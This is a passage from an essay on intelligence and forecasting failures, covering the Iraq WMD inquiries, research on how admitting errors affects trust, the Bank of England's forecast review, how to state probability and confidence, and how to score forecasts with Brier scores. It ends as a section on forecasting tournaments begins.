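The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a study for the CIA of why it was slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979, and he later led a small team that examined the lessons of Iraq. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, Jervis (2006) criticises the official inquiries for relying too much on hindsight and for political bias. He agrees that analysts failed to test alternatives and ignored negative evidence. But he argues that better methods would mostly have made them less confident, and would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons. Hidden weapons were the more plausible explanation for what anyone outside Saddam's circle could see. Israeli intelligence set up a group to argue the opposite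 case, but it failed to persuade.

The Commission similarly thought that serious discussion of the alternative would probably not have led analysts to the truth, but would have warned policymakers of the range of possibilities. That could still have mattered a great deal, because a president who is 65 per cent sure that weapons exist has much more reason to wait for inspectors than one who is 95 per cent sure. Nobody can establish that lower confidence would have stopped this war.

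Jervis also complains that the inquiries did not compare cases. If analysts relied on old assumptions and thin sources when they were right as well as when they were wrong, those habits cannot by themselves explain the error. The complaint is slightly unfair, since the Commission also studied Libya and Afghanistan, and the Butler review covered Libya, Iran, North Korea and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. But studying several countries is only useful if investigators check whether the faults they blame were absent from successful forecasts. Any service can do this with little effort by examining a few of its successful forecasts from the same year in the same way.

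### The dispute over political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments, and every analyst it asked denied having altered a judgment for political reasons. However, the commission was not authorised to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, according to a passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

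Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, disagreed with the Commission's conclusion. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence selectively to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome. Both sides can be partly right, because an analyst can truthfully say that nobody told her what to write even if her office makes some conclusions much easier to publish than others. The Commission itself heard that analysts would have found it very difficult to publish the idea that Saddam had disarmed, even as an exercise.

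The evidence of political influence is stronger for the British dossier. According to Gaskarth, Lord Hutton's earlier inquiry learned that the prime minister's office had wanted the document to make as strong a case as possible. Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that Blair's description of Iraq as a current and serious threat to British interests reflected his own beliefs and not the JIC's view. That finding came thirteen years after the invasion and followed several inquiries with narrower remits. A government that wants the public to accept an investigation should let the same investigators examine both the intelligence and how politicians used it, as Britain did with the Butler review.

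### The reforms after Iraq

Bush publicly accepted the Commission's central conclusion, as the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2005) reported, and the White House later endorsed 70 of the Commission's 74 recommendations. Congress had already created a Director of National Intelligence in December 2004, largely in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Commission wanted the new director to have real power over the agencies' budgets and staff. It also urged the president to question analysts sharply about what they did not know. In 2007 the director issued common standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Unlike a reorganisation, these standards address the faults that the Commission found.

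Gaskarth describes how Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) became more independent and got a more senior chair, and how the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) gained a new officer responsible for the accuracy of its reports. This officer answers to two board members, only one of whom runs operations, so the people who recruit a source no longer decide alone whether the source is reliable. In 2017 the National Security Adviser added a checklist for policymakers based on Chilcot's findings.

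Showing that these changes improved forecasts is much harder. Jervis thought the prospects for adequate reform were dim, partly because of his own experience. The CIA had commissioned an honest study from him of its work on Iran in the late 1970s, but several of the errors he found turned up again 25 years later in its work on Iraq. An institution can guard against this by naming someone to check a sample of new forecasts for the old faults at a fixed date, and by publishing what that person finds.

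### Trust since Iraq

The Commission's co-chairman, Charles Robb, hoped its report would be "a starting point to rebuild the confidence" that the error had shaken (RFE/RL, 2005). Politicians and allies remembered Iraq for years. Members of the British Parliament often referred to it in the 2013 debate in which they voted against military action in Syria. In 2018, when the government blamed Russia for poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, a Labour spokesperson cited the history of intelligence on weapons. Iraq was also one reason some European allies doubted American warnings about Ukraine in 2022.

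Public opinion of the US intelligence agencies depends heavily on the question asked. In a 2023 poll by the research centre AP-NORC, 18 per cent of American adults had a great deal of confidence in the agencies (Merchant, *Iraq WMD failures shadow US intelligence 20 years later*). In University of Texas polls, 58 per cent called them vital to protecting the country in 2023, and 62 per cent did in 2024. These results don't contradict each other, because a person can think an agency vital without having a great deal of confidence in it. Busby, Nguyen and Slick (2026), in *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*, say that support has been steady for six years. In 2024, 83 per cent rated the agencies effective at preventing terrorist attacks, but only 48 per cent thought they protected privacy well.

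British results are similar. For *Trust without knowledge* (2025), Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,068 adults in June 2023. Just under 60 per cent had high or moderate trust in the intelligence agencies and 6.4 per cent had none. In official figures, 56 per cent trusted the police and 27 per cent trusted the government. Most respondents knew little about the agencies, and 39 per cent could not say whether SIS was authorised to kill people.

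Merchant writes that the failures over Iraq did lasting damage to the credibility of American intelligence. That may be true, but the 18 per cent figure doesn't establish it, and none of these polls can show whether admitting the error helped. The Texas series goes back only to 2017, and Hiscoke and colleagues found no data on public trust in the British agencies before a 2012 study, so there is no baseline from before the war. Everyone also learned about the error and the admission at nearly the same time, so no comparable group heard that the weapons did not exist without also hearing the admission.

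Party loyalty also has a large influence on how people view the agencies. Under President Biden, between 69 and 73 per cent of Democrats called them vital, compared with between 51 and 67 per cent of Republicans. The effect of a report published in 2005 would have to be enormous to be detectable alongside the effects of party loyalty, terrorist attacks and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about surveillance. To measure the effect of an admission, researchers need to choose at random who hears one.

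### Experiments on admitting a mistake

Most of these experiments concern scientists, who also have reasons to keep quiet. The Association for Psychological Science reports a survey of 316 researchers in which 44 per cent had lost trust in at least one of their own findings. Only 17 per cent of those who had lost trust said their doubts were on the public record.

They may be worrying too much. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of an imaginary researcher who had published an interesting result, and to rate both again after reading what happened next. The table shows how much the ratings changed, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings are spread. One standard deviation in the initial ratings was about 2 points on a scale from −6 to +6.

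| What happened next | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher failed to repeat the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to repeat the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 |

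Participants saw a researcher who published the failure as just as capable as one who was right, and as more ethical. When somebody else failed to repeat the result, they also thought better of a researcher who agreed that it might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why. But every participant saw all of these endings, which encouraged comparison, while a reader of the news sees only one.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, surveyed 281 published scientists. Respondents overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt a scientist's reputation. They also judged that admitting the error would do less harm than refusing to, which is a weaker result than the gain Ebersole and colleagues found.

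In five later experiments, psychologists showed 2,420 members of the American public one version each of a made-up news story. In the story, another team had failed to repeat a professor's finding, and the professor either said "it looks like I was wrong", insisted that the effect was real, or gave no comment. In the three experiments that measured trust, people who read the admission thought the professor more trustworthy. In one of these, the professor's response explained about 8 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness ratings, a fairly large effect for a single sentence in a news story. An admission did not reliably raise trust in psychology, medicine or science as a whole, and in the final experiment it slightly reduced support for public funding of science compared with a story in which nobody had asked the professor to respond.

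The effect may be smaller than it looks. The psychologists dropped participants who could not remember how the professor had responded, which in the first experiment left 190 people in the group that read an admission but only 144 in the group that read "no comment". The two remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than the story they read.

The stakes were also low, since nobody had died because of the professor's error. Other research, on COVID-19, has found an association between publicly revised projections and lower trust in science. An official who admits an error can take some reassurance from the results about her own reputation, but much less about her agency's.

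Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks found that how well an apology restores trust depends on whether the failure was one of competence or integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), they showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. Some participants heard that she had not known the rules, and others that she had broken them on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial restored more when it was dishonesty. Their explanation is that most people accept that a competent person sometimes makes mistakes, but take one deliberate deception as evidence of what someone is like.

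This helps explain why admissions about Iraq satisfied so few critics. The Commission told Bush that the agencies had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong", which is an admission of incompetence. In September 2004 Blair said he could apologise for information that had turned out to be wrong, but not for removing Saddam. Many critics were accusing them of dishonesty, a charge that an apology for a mistake doesn't answer.

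Denying an accusation of dishonesty is safe only if the denial is true, because an inquiry with access to the papers is likely to find out. In a second experiment, Kim and his colleagues revealed afterwards whether the accused person was guilty. Those who had denied the charge and proved guilty did worse than those who had apologised. In a 2006 study, the same group also found that an apology for incompetence works better when people take all the blame themselves than when they partly blame circumstances. McMahon and Rholes saw no clear difference between the two kinds of apology in their central bank experiment, perhaps because people expect more personal responsibility from a job applicant than from a bank.

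### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

Inflation in the United Kingdom rose above 11 per cent in October 2022, far above anything the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he reported in April 2024. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) discusses his review and tests the Bank's forecasts against two simple methods. One assumes that inflation will stay at its latest known rate, and the other extrapolates from past inflation with a small statistical model. The table gives the average size of the errors in percentage points.

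| Method | One year ahead, 2014–18 | One year ahead, 2019–23 | Two years ahead, 2014–18 | Two years ahead, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.87 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 3.06 |
| Latest known rate | 1.32 | 3.09 | 2.03 | 3.57 |
| Statistical model | 1.09 | 2.80 | 1.34 | 3.04 |

The Bank's errors nearly tripled for forecasts one year ahead and more than tripled for those two years ahead, but the simple methods also did much worse. The Treasury surveys about 30 professional forecasters, and their errors were very close to the Bank's. Bernanke called unusually large errors in those years "probably inevitable".

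Comparing a forecast with others is a good way to separate bad luck from bad reasoning, because it shows what people could do with similar information at the time. But it cannot clear a forecaster completely. Coroneo had only 20 yearly forecasts to compare with the survey, too few to detect modest differences. She also points out that the Bank and the other forecasters may both have assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, and markets had repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank went on to set. Intelligence assessments can have shared mistakes too: most foreign services also wrongly believed that Iraq had banned weapons.

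Bernanke therefore looked at how the Bank worked as well as at its errors. Its staff combine the results of several models and adjust them by judgment. He recommended that they record each adjustment in detail, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether the model or the adjustment caused an error. He also wanted the Bank to examine its past errors systematically and put less emphasis on its central forecast.

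He recommended replacing fan charts, which show the range of likely inflation as a widening band, with written scenarios of what could go wrong and how the Bank might respond. Coroneo would use both. A scenario explains one risk well, but it doesn't show how likely that risk is, and the Bank may choose the wrong scenarios.

The Bank promised to act on all of the recommendations. By May 2025 it was publishing alternative scenarios beside its central forecast, and in November 2025 it began printing a short explanation from each member of its rate-setting committee in the minutes. Outsiders can check these changes in communication. Better records of staff judgment would do more to prevent the next error, but the public will learn whether the Bank keeps them only if it uses them to explain a future mistake.

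### What a useful admission contains

The analysts who forecast an invasion that did not happen could write to their minister: "On 4 March we told you there was an 80 per cent chance of invasion by the end of June. There was no invasion. We treated three reports as independent, but all three came from one man, and he had not seen the orders he described. Given what we knew in March, we should have said about 40 per cent. We have withdrawn two other papers that relied on him. We now put the chance of an invasion before December at 10 per cent. From today, a second office will check whether our sources are independent, and we will send you its results in January."

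With this letter, the minister can compare the quoted forecast with her own copy, reconsider decisions that relied on the withdrawn papers, and ask for the results in January. She can also see from the estimate of 40 per cent how much of the error was avoidable. If the analysts had reviewed the evidence and still thought that 80 per cent was right, they should have said so, because staff learn to avoid clear numbers when their institution apologises for a sound forecast. The letter does not cover the minister's own speeches, which somebody outside the service should examine.

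An empty admission usually leaves out the original forecast or quotes a milder version of it. The institution regrets that "mistakes were made" and reminds readers that the future is uncertain, although it was just as uncertain when the institution made its confident forecast. It may call the event unforeseeable without checking whether anyone foresaw it, or blame a single bad source without explaining why nobody checked that source. It announces a new committee or counts the recommendations it has accepted, but sets no date for reporting the results. The clearest sign that an admission was empty often comes a few months later, when the same office issues a new forecast on the same subject with the same confidence and no more information about its sources.

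## How to state probability and confidence

An institution can admit that a forecast was wrong only if people can tell what the forecast meant. In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the sentence, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, although they had all agreed to the same wording. The attack never came, and without a written number nobody could say how wrong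 the estimate had been.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to give each probability phrase a fixed meaning. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands of odds. They also ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Analysts would use "possible" without an adjective, and only for important events whose odds they could not estimate.

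Kent called himself a "mathematician" and his opponents "poets". One opponent told him that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that many readers were poets too, and would overlook a carefully chosen term however hard the writer worked on it. He gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt an official vocabulary. At about the same time, Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. They broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but not on what "possible" meant.

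### The American and British scales

The United States and Britain now each have an official vocabulary for probability. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive replaced the standards introduced after the Iraq failure. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets their professional standards. The table compares Kent's percentage bands with those in the directive and in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

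| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12 | Almost no chance: 1–5 | Remote chance: up to 5 |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20 | Highly unlikely: 10–20 |
| Probably not: 20–40 | Unlikely: 20–45 | Unlikely: 25–35 |
| Chances about even: 40–60 | Roughly even chance: 45–55 | Realistic possibility: 40 to just under 50 |
| Probable: 63–87 | Likely: 55–80 | Likely: 55–75 |
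| | Very likely: 80–95 | Highly likely: 80–90 |
| Almost certain: 87–99 | Almost certain: 95–99 | Almost certain: 95 to just under 100 |

American analysts would call a 40 per cent chance of invasion "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. British analysts have no term for an even chance, because their scale jumps from just under 50 per cent to 55. The meaning of "highly likely" has also changed. Kent treated it as a synonym for "almost certain", at 87 per cent or more, but in Britain it now means 80 to 90 per cent. An official who reads papers from both countries, or from different decades, can easily misread a term that its writer used correctly.

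### Likelihood and confidence

A probability describes how likely an event is, and analytic confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind that judgment. Either can be high when the other is low.

| Chance of invasion this year | Strong evidence | Thin evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Several well-placed sources agree that the neighbour's ruler will invade if the harvest fails, and harvests there fail six years in ten | One untested informant reports an order to attack |
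| 5 per cent | Satellite photographs and inspectors show the army in barracks, without fuel for a campaign | Nobody can observe the border region, and the analysts know only that the neighbour attacks about once every 20 years |

Suppose the analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that the informant is truthful. They put the chance of invasion at 90 per cent if he is truthful and 15 per cent if he is lying. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60 per cent. Checking his story for a week could move the forecast a long way in either direction, so the minister may want to wait if the delay would do little harm. In the harvest case, she would learn very little from more spying, so she should decide on the odds she has.

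Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far the probability might shift as new information arrives. British practice is close to this. Analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their sources, the rigour of their analysis and how quickly the situation is changing, and PHIA notes that the rating can show how open a judgment is to change.

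Writers confuse probability with confidence when they write "we have moderate confidence that the neighbour will invade". One reader will take this to mean a chance of about 60 per cent, and another as a comment on the sources. The agencies' October 2002 estimate on Iraq used confidence levels without explaining them, as the National Intelligence University (NIU) points out. According to the intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2008), a 2007 American military manual mixed up the two so badly that it contradicted the guidance of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Read literally, this rule does not forbid the sentence about moderate confidence, because that sentence gives no degree of likelihood.

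In spring 2011, officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that advisers can always condense such a range into a single best estimate, which is clearer and loses nothing the president needs to make his decision. Advisers can then explain separately what evidence might change the estimate.

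### What readers understand

Official definitions help only if readers apply them. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203. One group saw the words alone, a second could open a table of definitions, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over a term, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Readers' interpretations matched the directive 66 per cent of the time with the brackets and 32 per cent with the words alone. The table and the pop-up brought no substantial improvement. Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought the measure of agreement too strict and reanalysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, but reached the same conclusion about the agencies' methods.

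Institutions still often explain their probability terms separately from the text that uses them. The British military's Defence Intelligence, for example, uses the yardstick's terms in its public updates on the war in Ukraine and explains them in a separate infographic. David Budescu and colleagues had already tested putting the numbers next to the words, using terms from reports about climate change. In samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, readers came closer to the intended meaning with this format.

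*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. Adding words to a number brought no further benefit. Numbers had an advantage in this test because participants who read "70 per cent" only had to repeat it, but a minister reading a forecast has the same advantage.

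People should also pass on numbers more accurately than words, which matters because so many qualifications were lost on the way to the British dossier on Iraq. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell messages from official documents on politics, public health and other subjects, and found that numbers were more likely than words to convey the message accurately and without bias.

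A 1993 survey by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found that most people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but give them in words. One reason may be that words can imply advice. "There is some chance of an attack" and "an attack is doubtful" could both mean 20 per cent, but only the first suggests that the minister should do something. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey such implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey the probability itself, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than any recommendation. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, warn that writers may exploit this. Participants in a study by Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, used language strategically when they had an incentive to persuade. A service that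 wants the minister to act should therefore give her the number and then recommend the action openly.

### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

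| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the vague sentence reduced trust by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range also lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, but trust in the source hardly changed. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians who produced it about as much as the other readers did.

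The range also gave readers more information, since it put the unemployment figure within 5 per cent of the truth, while readers of the vague sentence had to guess how far off it was. That may be why readers trusted the range more. But readers in the second experiment thought the figure about equally uncertain whether the range was half as wide or twice as wide, so they may have valued the openness more than the information.

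In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. Again, giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly at most and did not affect trust in its source. Most of this evidence concerns facts that could in principle be checked today, such as the number of people out of work. It is encouraging for forecasters but may not fully apply to them, because their readers will also find out whether the event happened.

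### Decisions after forecast errors

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) studied what happens when people see the outcomes, using an earlier version of the road-salting game they later used to study false alarms. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiments in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the first, he analysed results from 284 of the 304 students who took part. Each simulated night, they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17 per cent.

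All participants saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and others saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. The table covers participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. It shows how much their decisions cost them per night, on average, compared with the best possible decisions. They rated their trust from 1 to 5.

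| Shown with the temperature | Cost, accurate forecasts | Cost, inaccurate forecasts | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Chance as days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |
| Advice only | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |

Larger errors hurt everyone's decisions, but they did less damage when participants could see the chance of freezing. On nights when salting was the right choice under both kinds of forecast, these participants salted more often as the errors grew (up from 64 to 72 per cent of the time), while the others salted less often (down from 63 to 58 per cent). LeClerc thinks a stated chance makes a miss look less like a failure. A simpler explanation is that the larger errors raised the chance of freezing while the forecast temperature stayed the same, so only participants who saw the percentage could tell that the danger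 had risen.

The format made no significant difference to decisions or trust among participants who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, even after the forecasts improved. Stating probabilities may therefore help a service keep its credibility through a period of inaccurate forecasts, but it is less likely to help a service that starts with a bad record.

When the chance of freezing was low, between 17 and 23 per cent, participants who saw that probability salted the roads less often than those who did not, although salting was the better choice. In a later experiment, LeClerc showed some participants both the probability and advice on whether to salt. They made better decisions overall than people who saw only a temperature, mainly because they wasted less salt. But they still left the roads untreated on more than half of the nights when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify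 salting. An analyst who warns of a 20 per cent chance of disaster should therefore expect some readers to treat that chance as safe.

### False precision and blame

British analysts express probability in words because most of their judgments do not come from quantitative data, and they do not want readers to take them as "overly precise", in PHIA's phrase. The argument is that an analyst who cannot tell 60 per cent from 65 should not pretend that she can.

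Friedman, Zeckhauser and three co-authors tested this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to match verbal categories consistently made them less accurate, even with the categories that American analysts use, so the extra detail was meaningful. Analysts who work without the regular feedback of a tournament may gain less from precise numbers. But an analyst who cannot distinguish 60 from 65 can say "about 60 per cent", which is still much clearer than a word that covers everything from 55 to 80.

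The objection applies more strongly to people who make estimates than to people who read them. Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner ran experiments on national security professionals for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. Analysts therefore need practice before they rely on their own numerical estimates.

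Analysts may also fear that a number will make them easier to blame. An analyst who gives an invasion a "10 per cent" chance cannot reinterpret that number if the invasion comes. But Collins and Mandel found that in the case analysts fear most, when an event happens after a forecaster has given it a low probability, numbers protected the forecaster's credibility better than words did. Words did better when the unlikely event did not happen, which is the more common outcome. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Vague words may still protect an analyst by letting her claim afterwards that she meant something else, but they leave the minister with a less clear forecast. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

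### A vague warning rewritten

Suppose the analysts in the small country have drafted this warning: "There is a serious possibility that our neighbour will take military action in the coming months." The minister cannot tell whether this covers a border skirmish, when the danger would pass, or whether to call up the reserves. A usable version would be longer:

"There is a 30 per cent chance that our neighbour's ground forces will enter our territory before 30 June and stay for at least 24 hours. We have low confidence in this estimate because we rely on satellite photographs and one informant. We assume that the troops near the border can attack without the reserves in the south. If we are wrong about that, the chance is about 5 per cent. We expect to know by 1 May whether the neighbour has moved field hospitals to the border. If it has, we will raise our estimate to about 60 per cent, and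 if not, we will lower it to about 10 per cent."

The number and the confidence level are in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires. ODNI also tells analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and to name signs that would change the judgment. PHIA wants them to understand what follows if an assumption proves wrong. The minister can also use the date in May. If she needs only three weeks to mobilise, she can prepare quietly now and decide once she knows about the hospitals.

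The analysts should also check that their estimates are consistent. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold on 1 May, weighted by how likely each one is. Their estimate of 30 per cent is consistent if they see a 40 per cent chance that the hospitals will move, since 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. If they are almost sure that the hospitals will move, their estimate of the chance of an invasion should already be close to 60 per cent, and they should tell the minister so now.

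## How to test and improve the accuracy of forecasts

The rewritten warning names an event, a date and a probability, so somebody can later check it. One check reveals little about accuracy, because a 30 per cent forecast of an invasion is compatible with both invasion and peace. A service can learn how accurate its analysts are by checking a few hundred forecasts, but few try. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience, many people in those agencies resist measurement and would rather have reviewers critique the analysis.

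### Keeping score

A good forecasting question passes what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will the neighbour call up at least 10,000 reservists before 30 April?" passes this test, provided the service also decides whose count will settle it, but "Will tension on the border rise?" does not. Analysts then record a probability and the date, and record any change as a new forecast.

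Once the outcomes are known, the service can calculate a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose two of the small country's analysts, Anna and Ben, answer the same five questions about the neighbour.

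| Will the neighbour... | Outcome | Anna | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close a border crossing by 31 March? | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.09 |
| call up reservists by 30 April? | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.09 |
| move field hospitals by 1 May? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| expel the ambassador by 31 May? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| invade by 30 June? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
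| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.06** |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, since she gave each of five events a 40 per cent chance and two of them happened. But her forecasts are almost useless to the minister because she rated an invasion exactly as likely as a closed border crossing. Ben always gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't, a skill called discrimination. His calibration is worse than Anna's because he was underconfident. Everything he put at 70 per cent happened, and nothing he put at 20 per cent did.

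The Brier score can be split to show both skills:

Brier score = V − D + C

V is the score of someone who always states the base rate, the overall share of events that happen. Here V is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. D measures discrimination, and C measures the squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Anna's score is 0.24 − 0 + 0 = 0.24, and Ben's is 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.06. Five questions are far too few to judge either of them, and scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard. If only 2 per cent of events happen, anyone can score about 0.02 by saying "2 per cent" every time.

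### A scorecard for Canadian intelligence

In the mid-2000s, a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat began to attach numerical probabilities to the forecasts in its internal drafts, but left them out of the finished reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which fifteen analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Two outside experts judged the outcomes.

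The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for the uncertainty of the events, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. Someone who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.240. The typical gap between a stated probability and the share of events that happened was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident, especially on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this caution comes from having to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and clients.

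These scores exclude some forecasts. About 16 per cent of the forecasts had no number because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might", and about 20 per cent of the numbered ones were too vague to check against what happened. When Mandel and Barnes added the missing forecasts back with middling values, the score rose to no more than 0.097, so the exclusions don't explain the good result. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence, with no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

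A more serious gap is that the score covers only events that somebody wrote a forecast about. The period includes the Arab uprisings of 2011, but if nobody had written a forecast about a particular revolt, the score would not include that failure. A service therefore also needs a list of important events that it wrote no forecasts about.

Underconfidence is easy to correct in past forecasts. Mandel and Barnes replaced each stated probability with a more extreme one, so that 75 per cent became 90 and 25 became 10. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and they warn other services not to copy it without studying their own records. The correction also turns 10 per cent into 0, so a service that applied it to every forecast would remove the one-in-ten warnings that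 a minister may most need to hear.

### Training, teams and selection

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament among five university groups. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and ran experiments on them during the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which forecasters answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

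The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

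The table gives average scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues counted the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the score on a two-outcome question, so these figures are half of theirs.
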